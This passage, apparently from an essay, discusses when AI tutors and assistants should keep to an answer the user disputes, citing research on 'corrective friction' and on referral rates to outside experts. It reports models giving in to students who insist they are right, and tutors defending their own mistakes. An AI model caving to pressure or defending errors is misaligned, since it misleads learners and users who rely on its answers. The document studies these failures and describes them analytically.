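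Disagreement can also help someone learn. *Position*, a 2026 paper on AI tutors, argues that students need "corrective friction", in which a tutor points out a misconception and challenges it supportively. It warns that models can still give in when a student writes "my notes say I'm right" or asks not to be told they are wrong. But a tutor also creates friction when it defends its own mistake, and a student is unlikely to notice the mistake. Firmness is easiest to justify when the assistant has checked its answer and the student can follow the check.

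It is weakest when the user knows something the assistant can't see, such as their own symptoms or what happened at work. Models often respond to such cases by referring the user to an outside expert or source, as they did in 57% of replies about health advice and 49% of those about legal advice in Alnasser and colleagues' tests. A doctor can examine the patient and the assistant can't, so the referral may well be right. But it doesn't settle whether the user's objection was correct, and it helps only people who can get to a doctor.
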